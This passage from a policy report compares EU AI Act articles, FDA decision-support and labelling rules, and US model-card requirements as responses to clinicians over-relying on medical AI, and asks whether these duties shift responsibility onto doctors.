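| 26 | Hospitals | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the AI, monitor it and keep its logs | 2 August 2028 |

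Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required manufacturers and hospitals to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to help staff develop it, taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the AI. Under the new text, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU said it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller ones.

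A hospital can therefore comply by running a suitable course without testing what staff learned or whether they catch more of the AI's errors. Article 4 also covers systems that aren't high-risk, such as a general chatbot that a hospital gives its staff.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions to include the level of accuracy that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also include the AI's performance for particular groups of patients. But the article doesn't specifically require a positive predictive value for each hospital's own patients. A manufacturer might disclose only sensitivity and specificity, which clinicians could easily misread when the disease is rare. The manufacturer gives this information to the hospital, which has to decide how much of it clinicians should see and in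 what form.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. These abilities add to awareness, which would be a weak safeguard on its own. The article doesn't require a test of whether they disregard the outputs they should.

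Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to tell the manufacturer about serious incidents. It doesn't specify what the training must cover or achieve.

The EU delayed the duties on high-risk medical devices by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients, start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

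Some products will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells a system for the first time in early 2028, it can generally keep selling the same model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030, which may matter to some public hospitals.

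The European Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other EU product laws already give equal protection. It can then limit what Articles 13 and 14 require of those products, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26. Hospitals will still receive information during the delay, because medical device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions covering warnings, performance characteristics and any special training users need.

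### FDA rules on decision support and labelling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as medical devices. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses. Under three of them, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support health professionals' decisions.

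The fourth condition is the most relevant to overreliance. As quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it requires that the software be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

This condition concerns what the software is for, and as worded, it doesn't require evidence that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or that doing so helps them find errors. Physicians in the CORA study could read the passages behind each answer, but wrong answers still often misled them.

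The FDA's current guidance on the exemption from device regulation is *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA warns that clinicians may over-rely on recommendations, especially when time is short, and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that image analysis generally stays under FDA oversight too, and that the guidance puts more emphasis on transparency as a protection against automation bias.

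These limits are sensible, since a clinician with only seconds to act can't review much. But the exemption is still based on the assumption that clinicians can judge a recommendation when they have time and can see the reasons for it. The experiments on AI explanations give reason to doubt that.

The FDA requires labelling for software it regulates as a device. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, a federal regulation from 2020, 21 CFR 892.2070, requires labels to describe the intended patients and users, the training users need and how the software performed in tests. Labels must also describe when the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor. These labels cover much of what a fact sheet would contain.

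The same regulation requires manufacturers to show that the software improves readers' performance when used as instructed. No other rule discussed here comes as close to requiring evidence about decisions. But the test covers the software as a whole, so manufacturers don't have to show that the warnings or training contributed to the improvement.

A product like CORA, which made physicians more accurate overall but less accurate when its advice was wrong, could also pass a test based on overall accuracy.

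### The US label for predictive tools

A different set of US rules covers AI built into electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

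ONC calls this information a "model card". In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes the requirements for model cards and risk management. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that developers will no longer have to review and update this information regularly. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements are still in force in early December. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped 14, but it still removed the model card requirement.

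Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

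Many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device rules, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will be patients' only federal protection against problems with them. That slightly overstates the gap, because a developer that wants to stay exempt from device regulation still has to let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation. But a hospital can't tell from the basis for one recommendation how often the tool is wrong, or whether anyone has tested it on similar patients.

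### Professional guidance

Health organizations recommend training even where the law doesn't require it. In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals train staff in the AI tools they use, monitor the tools after installing them and report safety problems.

*Developing healthcare workers' confidence in artificial intelligence*, published by Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab in 2022, recommended that clinicians receive general education about AI and training on each product they use. The product training is useful because a general course can't teach a radiologist which errors a particular system tends to make.

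### Why disclosure can be useful without changing decisions

ONC says clinicians rarely opened the model cards. That is a good reason not to count the cards as a bedside safeguard, but a weaker reason to abolish them. Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters on the rule argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI, set policy for it and monitor its safety.

A purchasing team can use the information to compare products. If a hospital treats mostly elderly patients and a developer tested its tool on younger adults, the team can ask for more evidence or choose another tool. Either step protects patients without requiring clinicians to spot a wrong output.

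Staff who monitor a tool need to know what performance to expect. Suppose a manufacturer states that its tool detects 80% of sepsis cases, and a hospital finds that it detected 55 of the last 100. The 95% confidence interval for the hospital's result runs from about 45% to 65%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Without the manufacturer's figure, the hospital would know that the tool had missed 45 patients, but not that this was far more than expected.

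Written claims also help establish who is accountable when something goes wrong. A hospital that used a tool in intensive care despite instructions that it was unsuitable there would bear some responsibility, as would a manufacturer that left a known weakness out of the instructions.

To illustrate the value of keeping records, Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The public learned these figures through a lawsuit over access to records. They show that reviewers changed many decisions but, like the override rates in a hospital's log, they don't show which decisions were right.

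There is little evidence on how much the model cards helped. Nonalgorithmic doesn't show that hospitals bought better tools or noticed failures sooner because of them. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings doesn't answer this either, because it covers the whole rule and not just the model cards. A large hospital can ask for the same information in its contracts, and again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small one may lack both the bargaining power to get it and the staff to use it.

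### Whether the duties shift responsibility to clinicians

Information and training can protect the organisations that provide them more than the clinicians who receive them. A manufacturer that has disclosed an error rate can argue that the hospital knew the risk, and the hospital can use its training records to argue that the doctor knew it too. But a doctor who knows the error rate still has to work out which outputs are wrong, and training doesn't provide the time to do that.

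In US product liability cases, many courts apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine to prescription drugs and devices. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A clear warning about AI errors could therefore help a manufacturer defend itself against a patient's claim, even if the warning didn't help the doctor catch those errors. The patient might still have other claims, such as one over a faulty design.

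Worry about blame may also lead clinicians to act on advice they doubt, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said it would.

The objection applies less to the AI Act than to the US exemption for decision support. The Act places its duties on organisations rather than individual doctors. Article 9 requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. A hospital that trained its radiologists but gave them no time to recheck images would also struggle to argue that it had provided the "necessary support" required by Article 26, although the Act doesn't define that phrase.

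The US exemption depends more heavily on the clinician. Software can avoid FDA review partly because a professional is supposed to be able to check its reasoning. If professionals can't do that reliably, patients get neither FDA review nor an effective human check.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by asking manufacturers to report readers' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong separately from the rest, instead of asking for more warnings. Manufacturers that test image-marking software on readers already know which cases those are, so they could often report this without running another study, though some studies would have too few AI errors to give a precise answer. None of the rules described here specifically requires that breakdown, but a hospital can ask for it before buying the software.
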